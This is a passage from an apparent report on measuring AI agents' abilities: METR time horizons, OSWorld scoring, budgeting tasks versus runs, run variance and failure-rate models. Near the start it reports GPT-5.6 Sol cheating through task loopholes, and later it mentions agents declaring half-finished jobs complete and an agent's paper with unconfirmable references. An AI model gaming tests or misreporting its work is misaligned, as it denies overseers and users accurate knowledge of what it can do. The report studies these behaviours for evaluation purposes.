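| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in an earlier evaluation, so GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below it under the first rule and far above it under the third. The values differ so much partly because the suite has few very long tasks. If a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50% is beyond them, so METR has to extrapolate.

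All three rules have drawbacks. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success gives credit for work that the model did not do. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three resulting values robust. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

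Fixing the loopholes and rerunning those tasks would give a better answer, but it takes time and money. Until someone does so, the most informative report gives all three values, as METR's does. METR also points out that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so two evaluators with the same rule may still disagree.

### Several headlines from one set of runs

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can carry out office work on a computer. Its 108 tasks average 27 checkpoints each, and most take a person over an hour. The binary score counts only tasks the agent completes, while the partial score also gives credit for the checkpoints it reaches. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 5 leads with a binary score of 44% and a partial score of 78%.

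The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 completes 39% of the tasks, compared with 33% for Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort level. But Claude has the higher partial score, 73% to 70%. The binary score, which counts only completed tasks, is more useful to a firm that wants to hand over whole tasks, because an invoice that is three-quarters complete still needs a person to finish it. Partial scores are better for following progress on tasks that hardly any agent can complete.

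Step limits can also reverse rankings. With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 completed under 5%. With 500 steps, GPT-5.5 stayed at 13% and Opus 4.7 reached 14%. The two models used different methods of controlling the computer, and GPT-5.5's presumably let it combine several actions in one step, so the same limit may have restricted Opus 4.7 more. The leaderboard also lists Claude Opus 5 twice, at 44% and 31%, with the same labels for effort and method, so those labels don't explain the difference.

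Evaluators can also get different results by scoring repeated attempts differently. In the joint exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others. An evaluator who averages the attempts gives partial credit for those tasks, while one who counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds gives full credit for all 45.

Trends leave even more room for choice. METR's time-horizon data have produced these estimates of how quickly the horizon doubles:

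| Estimate by | Success rate | Models since | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 50% | 2023 | 131 days |
| METR | 50% | 2024 | 89 days |
| AISI | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.2 months, or 4 with Claude Mythos Preview |

Horizons become about 17 times as long in a year if they double every 89 days, and about seven times as long if they double every 4.2 months. METR's two estimates use the same success rate and task suite, so the difference comes from the choice of starting year. AISI's figure happens to be close to METR's 131 days, but it doesn't independently confirm that estimate, because AISI used METR's data with a different success rate and period.

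Each trend also depends on a small number of models. For its own cyber tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months the following February. Leaving out any one model would have put the later estimate between 4.1 and 5 months. The choices of success rate, starting date and token budget can more than double the growth a forecast predicts for a year, so a forecast that quotes a doubling time without them is incomplete.

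### The sizes compared

The table collects the measured effects. They come from different tests and models, so they do not form a ranking of the causes.

| Cause | Where evaluators measured it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The Last Ones, two checkpoints of one model | 3 and 6 successes in 10 runs |
| Safeguards | No separate measurement | Unknown |
| API provider | GPQA Diamond, open models | Differences for every model, varying in size |
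| Interface | SWE-bench Verified; TAU-bench | Up to 3%; 23 points (developers' figures) |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Token budget | Humanity's Last Exam; SWE-Bench Pro | 12 points; 0.3 points |
| Token budget | AISI's cyber tasks, best models | Horizon of about 2 or 14 hours |
| Computing resources | Terminal-Bench 2.0; SWE-bench | 6 points; 1.5 points |
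| Task subset | SWE-bench Verified with 23 problems missing | At most about 3 points for a score of 70% |
| Grader | Fraud and leaks of information | Disagreement with people in 23% and 28% of cases |
| Treatment of cheating | METR's suite, GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |
| Binary or partial credit | OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 44% or 78% |
| Period and success rate | METR's time-horizon data | 89 days or about 4 months |

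Adding up these figures won't predict the gap between two evaluators' results, because the causes interact. For instance, losing a tool barely matters when the agent has a large token budget but could ruin a run with a small one.

A fixed scaffold would remove only some of these differences. Two evaluators could use the same scaffold and still report horizons of 11 and 270 hours for the same model. Evaluators who keep complete logs can settle several disagreements without running the agent again. They can apply another grader, treat cheating differently, switch between binary and partial credit, or restrict the comparison to the tasks both ran. Seah and colleagues also used finished runs to estimate the success rate under smaller token budgets, by counting only the successes that came within each budget. This method works if the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller budget,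 which is doubtful for an agent that knows its limit and plans around it.

Differences in the model, provider, scaffold or memory limit require new runs, and so does a larger budget. Agreeing on these settings in advance is much more useful than it is for differences that don't require new runs, particularly when each run takes days.

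## What accuracy a given budget buys

Two evaluators who agree on every setting will still get different scores, because an agent rarely does the same thing twice and each evaluator can test it on only a sample of the tasks that matter. More tasks and more runs both reduce this chance variation, but they cost very different amounts and affect accuracy differently. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide how many of each to pay for.

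### What the money pays for

Some costs arise once per task, such as designing it, building its environment and grader, and checking that a person can solve it. To express difficulty in human terms, the evaluator also has to time people doing the task. METR typically has about four engineers attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. At an assumed $100 an hour, four attempts at a 16-hour task would cost $6,400, and METR gets no completion time from failed attempts.

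A contributor to the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that the human baselines for two of METR's task collections took several researcher-years and are still incomplete. The gaps are largest among the longest tasks, where baselines cost the most. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

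Other costs recur with every run. Tokens cost less than $2 a run on HAL's short benchmarks, roughly $85 for a full-length attempt at The Last Ones and up to $3,000 in the CRUX team's research experiment. Evaluators who host an open model themselves pay for GPU time instead. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) used about 3,500 hours of it for 40,000 software-repair runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, or about five minutes per run.

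Human review can cost more than the run. If someone earning $60 an hour spends half an hour reading the log of a $2 run, the total cost is $32. METR limits this expense by having language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, which several people then check. The roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon evaluation could in theory take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review the flagged runs.

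### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know an agent's average success rate on some kind of work. It builds n tasks at a cost of cₜ each and makes k runs of each task at a cost of cᵣ per run:

Total cost = n(cₜ + k·cᵣ)

The score will differ from the agent's true average for two reasons. The agent finds some tasks easier than others, so the score depends on which tasks the evaluator happened to choose. B stands for this variance between tasks. The agent may also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and W stands for this variance between runs of the same task. If the tasks are a random sample and the runs are independent:

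Variance of the score = (B + W/k)/n

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and the usual 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. Adding runs per task reduces only the W part of the variance, while adding tasks reduces all of it.

To find the best number of runs for a budget C, replace n in the second formula with C/(cₜ + k·cᵣ), the number of tasks the evaluator can afford:

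Variance = (B·cₜ + W·cᵣ + k·B·cᵣ + W·cₜ/k)/C

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on k. One grows as k rises and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

k = √(W·cₜ / (B·cᵣ))

The budget C has dropped out. An evaluator that receives more money should therefore build more tasks rather than repeat each one more often.

As an illustration, take B = 0.15, W = 0.10, $5,000 to build a task and $50 for a run. The formula gives k = 8.2, or about eight runs per task. With $540,000, the evaluator could choose any of these designs:

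| Runs per task | Tasks | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | ±9.5 points |
| 3 | 104 | ±8.2 points |
| 8 | 100 | ±7.9 points |
| 20 | 90 | ±8.1 points |
| 100 | 54 | ±10.4 points |

Anything from three to 20 runs per task is nearly as good as eight, so an evaluator needs only rough estimates of the costs and variances. METR's six runs per task fall within this range. But even the best design leaves a margin of error of about 8 points, and halving it would take four times the budget.

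The two variances are invented but plausible. For tasks scored as pass or fail, B and W add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate, so a total of 0.25 describes an agent that succeeds half the time. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each task with mixed results, B would be 0.17 and W 0.08.

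### Tasks that already exist, and runs that cost $1,000

When the tasks already exist, cₜ is zero and so is the formula's value for k. In practice, the evaluator should run as many different tasks as possible once each, and repeat tasks only after running them all.

If an evaluator has only 100 tasks, running each one eight times gives a margin of ±7.9 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to ±7.6. Further runs barely help because the evaluator is using a sample of 100 tasks to estimate performance on all tasks of this kind. If it only wants to know how well the agent does on those 100 tasks, the variation between tasks (B) no longer matters, and the margin falls from ±6.2 points with one run of each task to ±2.2 with eight. A precise benchmark score can therefore still be a poor estimate of the agent's ability on tasks of this kind.

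Sharing tasks also lowers the best number of runs per model. If ten models attempt the same tasks, each model's share of the $5,000 is $500, and the best number falls from about eight to between two and three. The money saved on repeat runs pays for more tasks, which makes every model's score more accurate.

If a run costs $1,000 and a task still costs $5,000 to build, the best number of runs per task is about two. The $540,000 then pays for 77 tasks, with a margin of ±10 points. But a task that costs $1,000 to run is probably long, and long tasks are also expensive to build. If building a task cost $100,000, the formula would again give eight runs, because it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The same money would then pay for five tasks, with a margin of ±35 points.

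### How much scores vary between runs

Most papers on agents report a score from a single run of each task. Bjarnason and colleagues tested how reliable such scores are on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software faults. They combined three open models with two scaffolds to make six agents, and ran each agent on the whole benchmark ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs.

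For the same agent at the same temperature, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a new model scores 2 or 3 points more than its predecessor on a single pass, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

Runs varied even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the likeliest next word, because rounding and the way servers group requests introduce small differences. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview scored between 18.2% and 21.4% at temperature zero. Its average at zero was 11 points lower than at its recommended temperature, so an evaluator who chose zero for repeatability would have understated the model's ability.

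Small differences matter because everything an agent writes influences what it does next. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens in both, then phrased its next thought slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

The median standard deviation between passes was 1.5 points, which implies a W of about 0.11, close to the value in the illustration. With that much variation, according to Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a true 2-point difference with 80% probability takes nine passes per agent, or 4,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 passes, because halving the difference quadruples the number required.

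These calculations treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so they show only how to tell which of two agents is better on SWE-bench Verified. To tell which is better at repairing software in general, an evaluator would also have to include the variance between tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect runs of longer tasks to vary more, since an early difference has more time to grow. They did not test this, and neither of their scaffolds summarised old messages, which scaffolds for long tasks usually do. But W, the variance between runs of the same task, can't exceed 0.25 when tasks are scored as pass or fail. If long tasks raised W from 0.10 to 0.25, an evaluator could keep W/k the same by increasing k, the number of runs per task, two and a half times. It is harder to compensate for having only a handful of tasks.

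Repeating each task narrows the margin of error and also shows how consistently an agent succeeds, which a single run can't show. In its other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 53% at least once but only 16% every time. A firm that can check the agent's work cheaply and discard the failures will care most about the 53%, while one that can't will care more about the 16%.

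### Telling two models apart

Suppose two models have true success rates of 50% and 53%, and an evaluator gives each model its own random sample of n tasks and runs each task once. The variance of the difference between their scores is about 0.5/n. For a 3-point gap to reach the usual 95% threshold, 1.96 × √(0.5/n) must be no more than 0.03, which requires about 2,100 tasks per model.

Even that sample gives the evaluator only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference, because the measured gap will be smaller than 3 points about half the time. The evaluator would need about 4,400 tasks per model for an 80% chance.

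Pairing, which means giving both models the same tasks, makes the comparison much more efficient. A hard task lowers both scores and an easy one raises both, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. If r is the correlation between the two models' success rates across tasks:

Variance of the difference = 2(B(1 − r) + W/k)/n

The more alike the models find the tasks, the more pairing helps. With the illustrative variances and an assumed correlation of 0.8, a 3-point gap reaches the 95% threshold with these numbers of tasks:

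| | One run per task | Eight runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks for each model | 2,100 per model | 1,400 per model |
| Same tasks for both models | 1,100 | 360 |

Repeated runs are much more useful in a paired comparison, because pairing removes most of the variation between tasks and leaves mostly variation between runs. At $5,000 a task and $50 a run, the cheapest design in the table costs about $2.1 million, compared with about $21 million for separate tasks and single runs. Both are far too much to spend on detecting a 3-point gap, so evaluators who have to build their own long tasks should look for much larger differences.

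The evaluator must also pair the results by task. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to AISI's open-source Inspect, it compared the model o3's scores task by task and found that o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. The difference is hard to see in o3's time horizons, which were 94 minutes in Vivaria (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes in Inspect (interval 39 to 150). The intervals overlap heavily because they are wide, and they are wide mainly because they allow for a different choice of tasks, even though both systems used the same ones.

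### How METR estimates a time horizon

A time horizon summarises an agent's success on tasks of very different lengths. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and now applies it to 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

1. People with relevant skills attempt each task while METR times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's value instead.
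2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's probability of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, so it falls in an S-shape from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. For a task of length t:

Probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

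METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent's 50% horizon is four hours, its 80% horizon is one hour when β is 1 but only 15 minutes when β is 0.5. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how reliable they are on short tasks.

METR calculates a confidence interval for an agent's horizon by simulating a different choice of tasks. The 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and an agent that solves one task in a family is more likely to solve the others. A program randomly draws families from the real data, then tasks from those families and runs from those tasks, allowing repeats at each stage. It refits the curve and records the horizon, then repeats the process. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval. Ignoring the families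 would treat related tasks as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

Adding more long tasks can make a horizon estimate more precise. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon changed little, from 289 minutes to 320, but the upper end of the interval fell from 1,268 minutes to 729.

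The newest models' horizons depend largely on the suite's five tasks of 16 hours or more. With the illustrative variances, six runs on each would measure the success rate to within 36 percentage points, and unlimited runs would improve this only to 34. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR now warns that this suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

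The interval also leaves out some kinds of error. METR (2026) found that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, and resampling tasks can't reveal that dependence. The method also treats each task's human time as exact, although it may be a guess or come from only a few people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous forum post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reports that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. It also reports that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, since a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. The author says that AI wrote practically all the analysis code, so the figures need an independent check.

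Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. This makes sense because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, leaving the growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. METR may have introduced one by giving its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

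METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for the agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 models, and it predicted held-out results better. They found that difficulty hardly increases between two and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential trend. But if the curve has the wrong shape, adding tasks will narrow the interval without removing the error.

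METR has since extended its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The longer tasks should help with the shortage of very long tasks in the suite. The open-ended tasks raise the cost of each run, because people may have to grade the results. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs.

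Evaluations before a release have smaller budgets. In September, METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested its abilities on five tasks. Five tasks are too few to place a model precisely on a trend line, but METR was asking whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. Detecting a dramatic effect takes far less data than detecting a difference of a few points.

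### What the record of a run can add

An evaluator who can afford only a few runs can still learn more from each one by analysing its record. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program, developed mainly at UK AISI, that turns a run's record into a timeline. The program extracts facts such as token use, messages from people and the points at which the scaffold summarised older text. Language models then label what the agent was doing at each turn, using categories the evaluator defined beforehand. Reviewers can trace every label back to the passage it describes.

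Pilditch and colleagues tried the program on a run from the CRUX team's research experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the question about detecting shifts in tables of data. Subagents generated 89% of the run's roughly 13 million tokens. The program labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. Writing and reviewing the paper took about three-quarters of the tokens used for new work, while thinking up solutions took about 22,000 tokens, or less than 0.2%. Pilditch and colleagues could not confirm 18 of the 46 references in the agent's paper in public registries, compared with 4 of 69 in the human researchers' paper on the same question.

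Problems with the environment may also explain part of the agent's poor performance. The timeline shows that it spent much of the early part of the run sorting out permissions, often with help from a person.

The best reason to read the records is to find such faults, because repeating runs doesn't remove them. For example, more runs with AISI's misconfigured router would have narrowed the interval around the wrong score, but a careful reading of the records could expose the problem.

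Reading a single run more closely does not increase the sample size. The 580 labelled outputs all follow from the same early decisions, so they are not independent observations, and n and k in the cost model are both still 1. The outputs can't show how often the agent would neglect new ideas, or whether it would do so on another question. Pilditch and colleagues say that their program does not make a small number of observations statistically sufficient.

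The labels are uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each output five times and gave 82% of them the same label every time. That shows consistency rather than accuracy. The agent was also Claude Opus 4.7, so the model may have overlooked its own mistakes. Each output received only one main label, so the program could have missed ideas that the agent formed while doing something else. Checking the labels would require people to label a sample of the outputs independently.

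An evaluator also cannot tell from a single record what caused the agent's behaviour. Pilditch and colleagues suggest making the agent compare several ideas before it starts writing, but testing whether this helps would take repeated runs with and without the change. If the change raised the success rate from 20% to 50%, an evaluator would need about 36 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At $3,000 a run, the experiment would cost about $216,000, excluding the cost of having people read the papers.

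## Whether short tests predict results on long tasks

When one run costs thousands of dollars, evaluators look for a cheaper test that leads to the same conclusions. They can run only some of the tasks in an expensive suite, which works if agents' scores on those tasks predict their scores on the whole suite. They can also replace long tasks with short ones, which works only if an agent's results on an hour's work predict its results on a week's. The evidence for this second assumption is much weaker.

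### Running part of a suite

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied how many tasks evaluators could drop from eight benchmarks and still rank the agents correctly. Seven of the benchmarks come from HAL, which Ndzomga co-authored, and the eighth is Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table shows the model fees for running one agent through each benchmark once, and how many tasks Ndzomga's method keeps.

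| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (web navigation) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | 95 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | 21 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | 82 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $67 | $625 | 4 |
| CoreBench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | $66 | $510 | 15 |
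| USACO (competition programming) | 307 | $56 | $276 | 93 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 | 28 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 89 | Not published | Not published | 39 |

The method keeps the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, can't distinguish good agents from bad ones. In item response theory, the statistical theory of examinations, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving it. That product is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.09 at 10%.

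The filter removes 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven of the benchmarks. It fails on SciCode, where only four tasks are of medium difficulty. On the other six HAL benchmarks, it would save about $447 of the roughly $720 it typically costs to evaluate an agent, if fees are proportional to the number of tasks.

Ndzomga used a rank correlation to measure how well the order of agents was preserved. It is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The middling tasks gave an average of 0.95 for a new agent, 0.93 for agents in a scaffold missing from the earlier data, and 0.95 for agents that joined the leaderboards later. Absolute scores were harder to predict. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, predictions explained 90% of the variation in full scores for new agents, but 71% for later agents and 65% for agents in unfamiliar scaffolds.

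These correlations overstate how well the reduced suites predict the full rankings, because the kept tasks also count towards the full score and Ndzomga took both scores from the same runs. An agent that got lucky on a kept task therefore rose in both rankings. On Terminal-Bench, which had by far the most agents, random subsets of the same size did as well on average as the middling tasks. Choosing middling tasks mainly protects evaluators from drawing a poorly predictive subset of a small benchmark. On CoreBench Hard, random subsets gave correlations between 0.59 and 0.91, compared with 0.90 for the middling tasks.

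With unfamiliar scaffolds, about one pair of agents in ten came out in the wrong order. The agents in most of these pairs probably performed similarly, and buyers often have to choose between such agents.

### Why the right order can hide a crossed threshold

A safety threshold concerns what a model can do, regardless of how it ranks against others. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least five of the 30 hardest tasks in a hacking suite. Almost no earlier agents solved these tasks, so the filter removes all 30. Model A solves 60% of the medium-difficulty tasks and two of the hardest, while Model B solves 70% and eight. The reduced suite correctly ranks B above A, but its scores don't show that only B has crossed the threshold.

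The hardest tasks alone are a poor basis for ranking agents. When Ndzomga selected only those tasks, the average rank correlation fell to 0.64 because most agents failed nearly all of them. But a model's first success on such a task may be the most important result in a safety evaluation.

Evaluators can't reliably estimate an agent's score on the full suite from its score on a reduced one. On Online Mind2Web, the estimates for unfamiliar scaffolds were worse than giving every agent the average score, even though the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. Ndzomga advises against using reduced suites for claims about absolute ability.

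Reduced suites also help little with the longest evaluations. An evaluator needs results from five to ten agents on the full suite before it can identify the tasks of middling difficulty. Even then, keeping 40% of METR's five tasks of 16 hours or more would leave only two.

### The constant-failure-rate model

To predict results on long tasks from short ones, an evaluator needs a rule for how success falls with length. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of a skilled person's work. If λ is this failure rate, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

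Probability of success = e^(−λt)

The agent then has a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon, and doubling the length of a task squares its success rate. An agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks would complete 43% of eight-hour tasks and 1.5% of 40-hour tasks, so evaluators could use an afternoon of cheap tests to predict how the agent would do on a week's work.

The model also fixes the ratio between horizons. The horizon for a success rate p is −ln p/λ, and λ cancels when one horizon is divided by another:

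80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. He found that an exponential curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter, though he made no formal statistical comparison. An exponential curve predicts that the 80% horizon will be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR had estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

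People succeeded on long tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict. Their success rate was about half at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

A good exponential fit doesn't prove that a chain of subtasks is the cause. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports that models' results also fit an exponential fairly well on a collection of mathematical programming problems. Many of those problems depend on one correct insight rather than a long series of error-free steps.

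### A harder case: Claude Opus 4.5

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original suite of 170 tasks. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, that 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. On the same assumption, an evaluator who knew only the 27-minute figure would have predicted a 50% horizon of 84 minutes, less than a third of METR's estimate.

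The estimate for Opus 4.5 is very uncertain. METR's interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. At a ratio of 0.32, the low end would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from METR's estimate of 27 minutes. METR also read both horizons off the same fitted curve, so they aren't independent measurements. But other models were also below 0.32. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which gives ratios of about 0.17 to 0.25.

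According to a reader's comment in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Opus 4.5 completed about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to 16. A failure rate per minute that is the same for every task can't explain this, because it would make success less likely on longer tasks. The commenter says that most of the two-to-four-hour tasks were about cybersecurity, and if so, the kind of task mattered more than its length.

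### Mixing easy and hard tasks

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used Weibull curves. These have an extra parameter, k, which is below 1 if the failure rate falls during a task, 1 if it is constant and above 1 if it rises. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people was 0.37.

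A footnote in his own 2025 paper gives a good reason to doubt this conclusion: some tasks may be harder per minute than others. If an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, but the rates differ between tasks, the failure rate will still appear to fall when averaged over the suite. The hard tasks account for most of the early failures, and the successes on longer tasks come mainly from the easy ones.

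A hypothetical suite shows that differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length could produce the whole gap for Opus 4.5. Suppose that at every length, 40% of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and 60% are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours, and that the agent's failure rate stays constant during each task. The table compares this suite with a single constant failure rate for all tasks and with a METR-style curve drawn through the two published horizons.

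| Task length | Single constant rate | Mixture of two constant rates | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 32% | 33% |
| 40 hours | 0.3% | 13% | 22% |

The mixture reproduces both horizons, so the ratio of 0.09 doesn't show that the failure rate changes within a task. It is still evidence against using a single rate to predict results across a varied suite. Zhao (2026) generalises this point in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proving that for any curve of METR's type whose 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, some mixture of constant rates produces exactly the same curve.

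The agent's 80% horizon is nearly six hours on the easy tasks and about ten minutes on the hard ones, so the 27-minute horizon for the mixture describes neither kind. Knowing which kind of task a particular long job is would help more in predicting the agent's results on it than measuring the average more precisely.

METR's real tasks do seem to differ in this way. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the time a task takes humans determined an agent's chance of success, all of the agent's runs on a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time. The runs actually agreed 83% of the time. Agents tend to consistently succeed or consistently fail on a task, for reasons that its length doesn't capture.

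### Testing for a constant rate with repeated runs

Repeated runs can help to distinguish a failure rate that falls during a task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. If a task of length t has a constant failure rate λ, two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the probability that a single run succeeds on an equally hard task twice as long. Across a suite, two runs of a one-hour task should therefore both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does, if the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths.

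Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For most frontier models, double successes were more common than they would be at a constant failure rate, which suggests that the rate rises during a task, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. The difference was statistically significant for all five frontier models in METR's first data release and for nine of ten in the second. In the second release, it was not significant for any model when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

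Longer tasks may also be harder in kind, so that difficulty grows faster than the time humans need. This can't be distinguished from a rising rate in METR's data, because they never include the same task at two lengths. Zhao proposes giving agents nested sections of one task, with several runs of each. Zhao's paper also needs an independent check because AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, though Zhao checked the proofs and results.

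Predictions depend heavily on k. For an agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, the predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks is 69% if k is 0.6 (as in the curves that Ord accepted), 43% if k is 1, and 9% if k is 1.5 (close to Zhao's median estimate for the newer data). The values 0.6 and 1.5 don't conflict, because the first describes an average across tasks and the second describes a single task, so an evaluator has to know which of the two it is trying to predict.

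Predictions of how long a task agents can complete with very high reliability are even less certain. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and the type of curve METR uses fit the existing data about equally well, but the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve is only a twentieth as long.

### Comparing models on short and long tasks

Short tasks could still be useful if the models that do best on them also do best on long ones. METR's original paper offers some support for this. The length of task that models complete 80% of the time (the 80% horizon) had doubled every 204 days, and the longer 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days, so progress on shorter tasks was a good guide to progress on longer ones over several years.

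Performance on shorter tasks was a poorer guide to which of two recent models was ahead on longer ones. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a longer 80% horizon than Claude Opus 4.5 (32 minutes compared with 27), but Opus 4.5 had the longer 50% horizon. A buyer with half-hour jobs and one with five-hour jobs might therefore have chosen different models, although the five-minute difference at 80% could easily be due to chance.

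The relationship between length and difficulty could also change on tasks longer than those in today's suites. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume it will stay linear, because they found a flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. Length may also be a poor guide to difficulty in other fields. They cite METR's finding that human time had little correlation with AI success on video-understanding tasks.

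Some failures have little chance to occur in a short test. Examples from Chen and colleagues include losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job complete and drifting from the original goal. They consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

### Screening models before a long test

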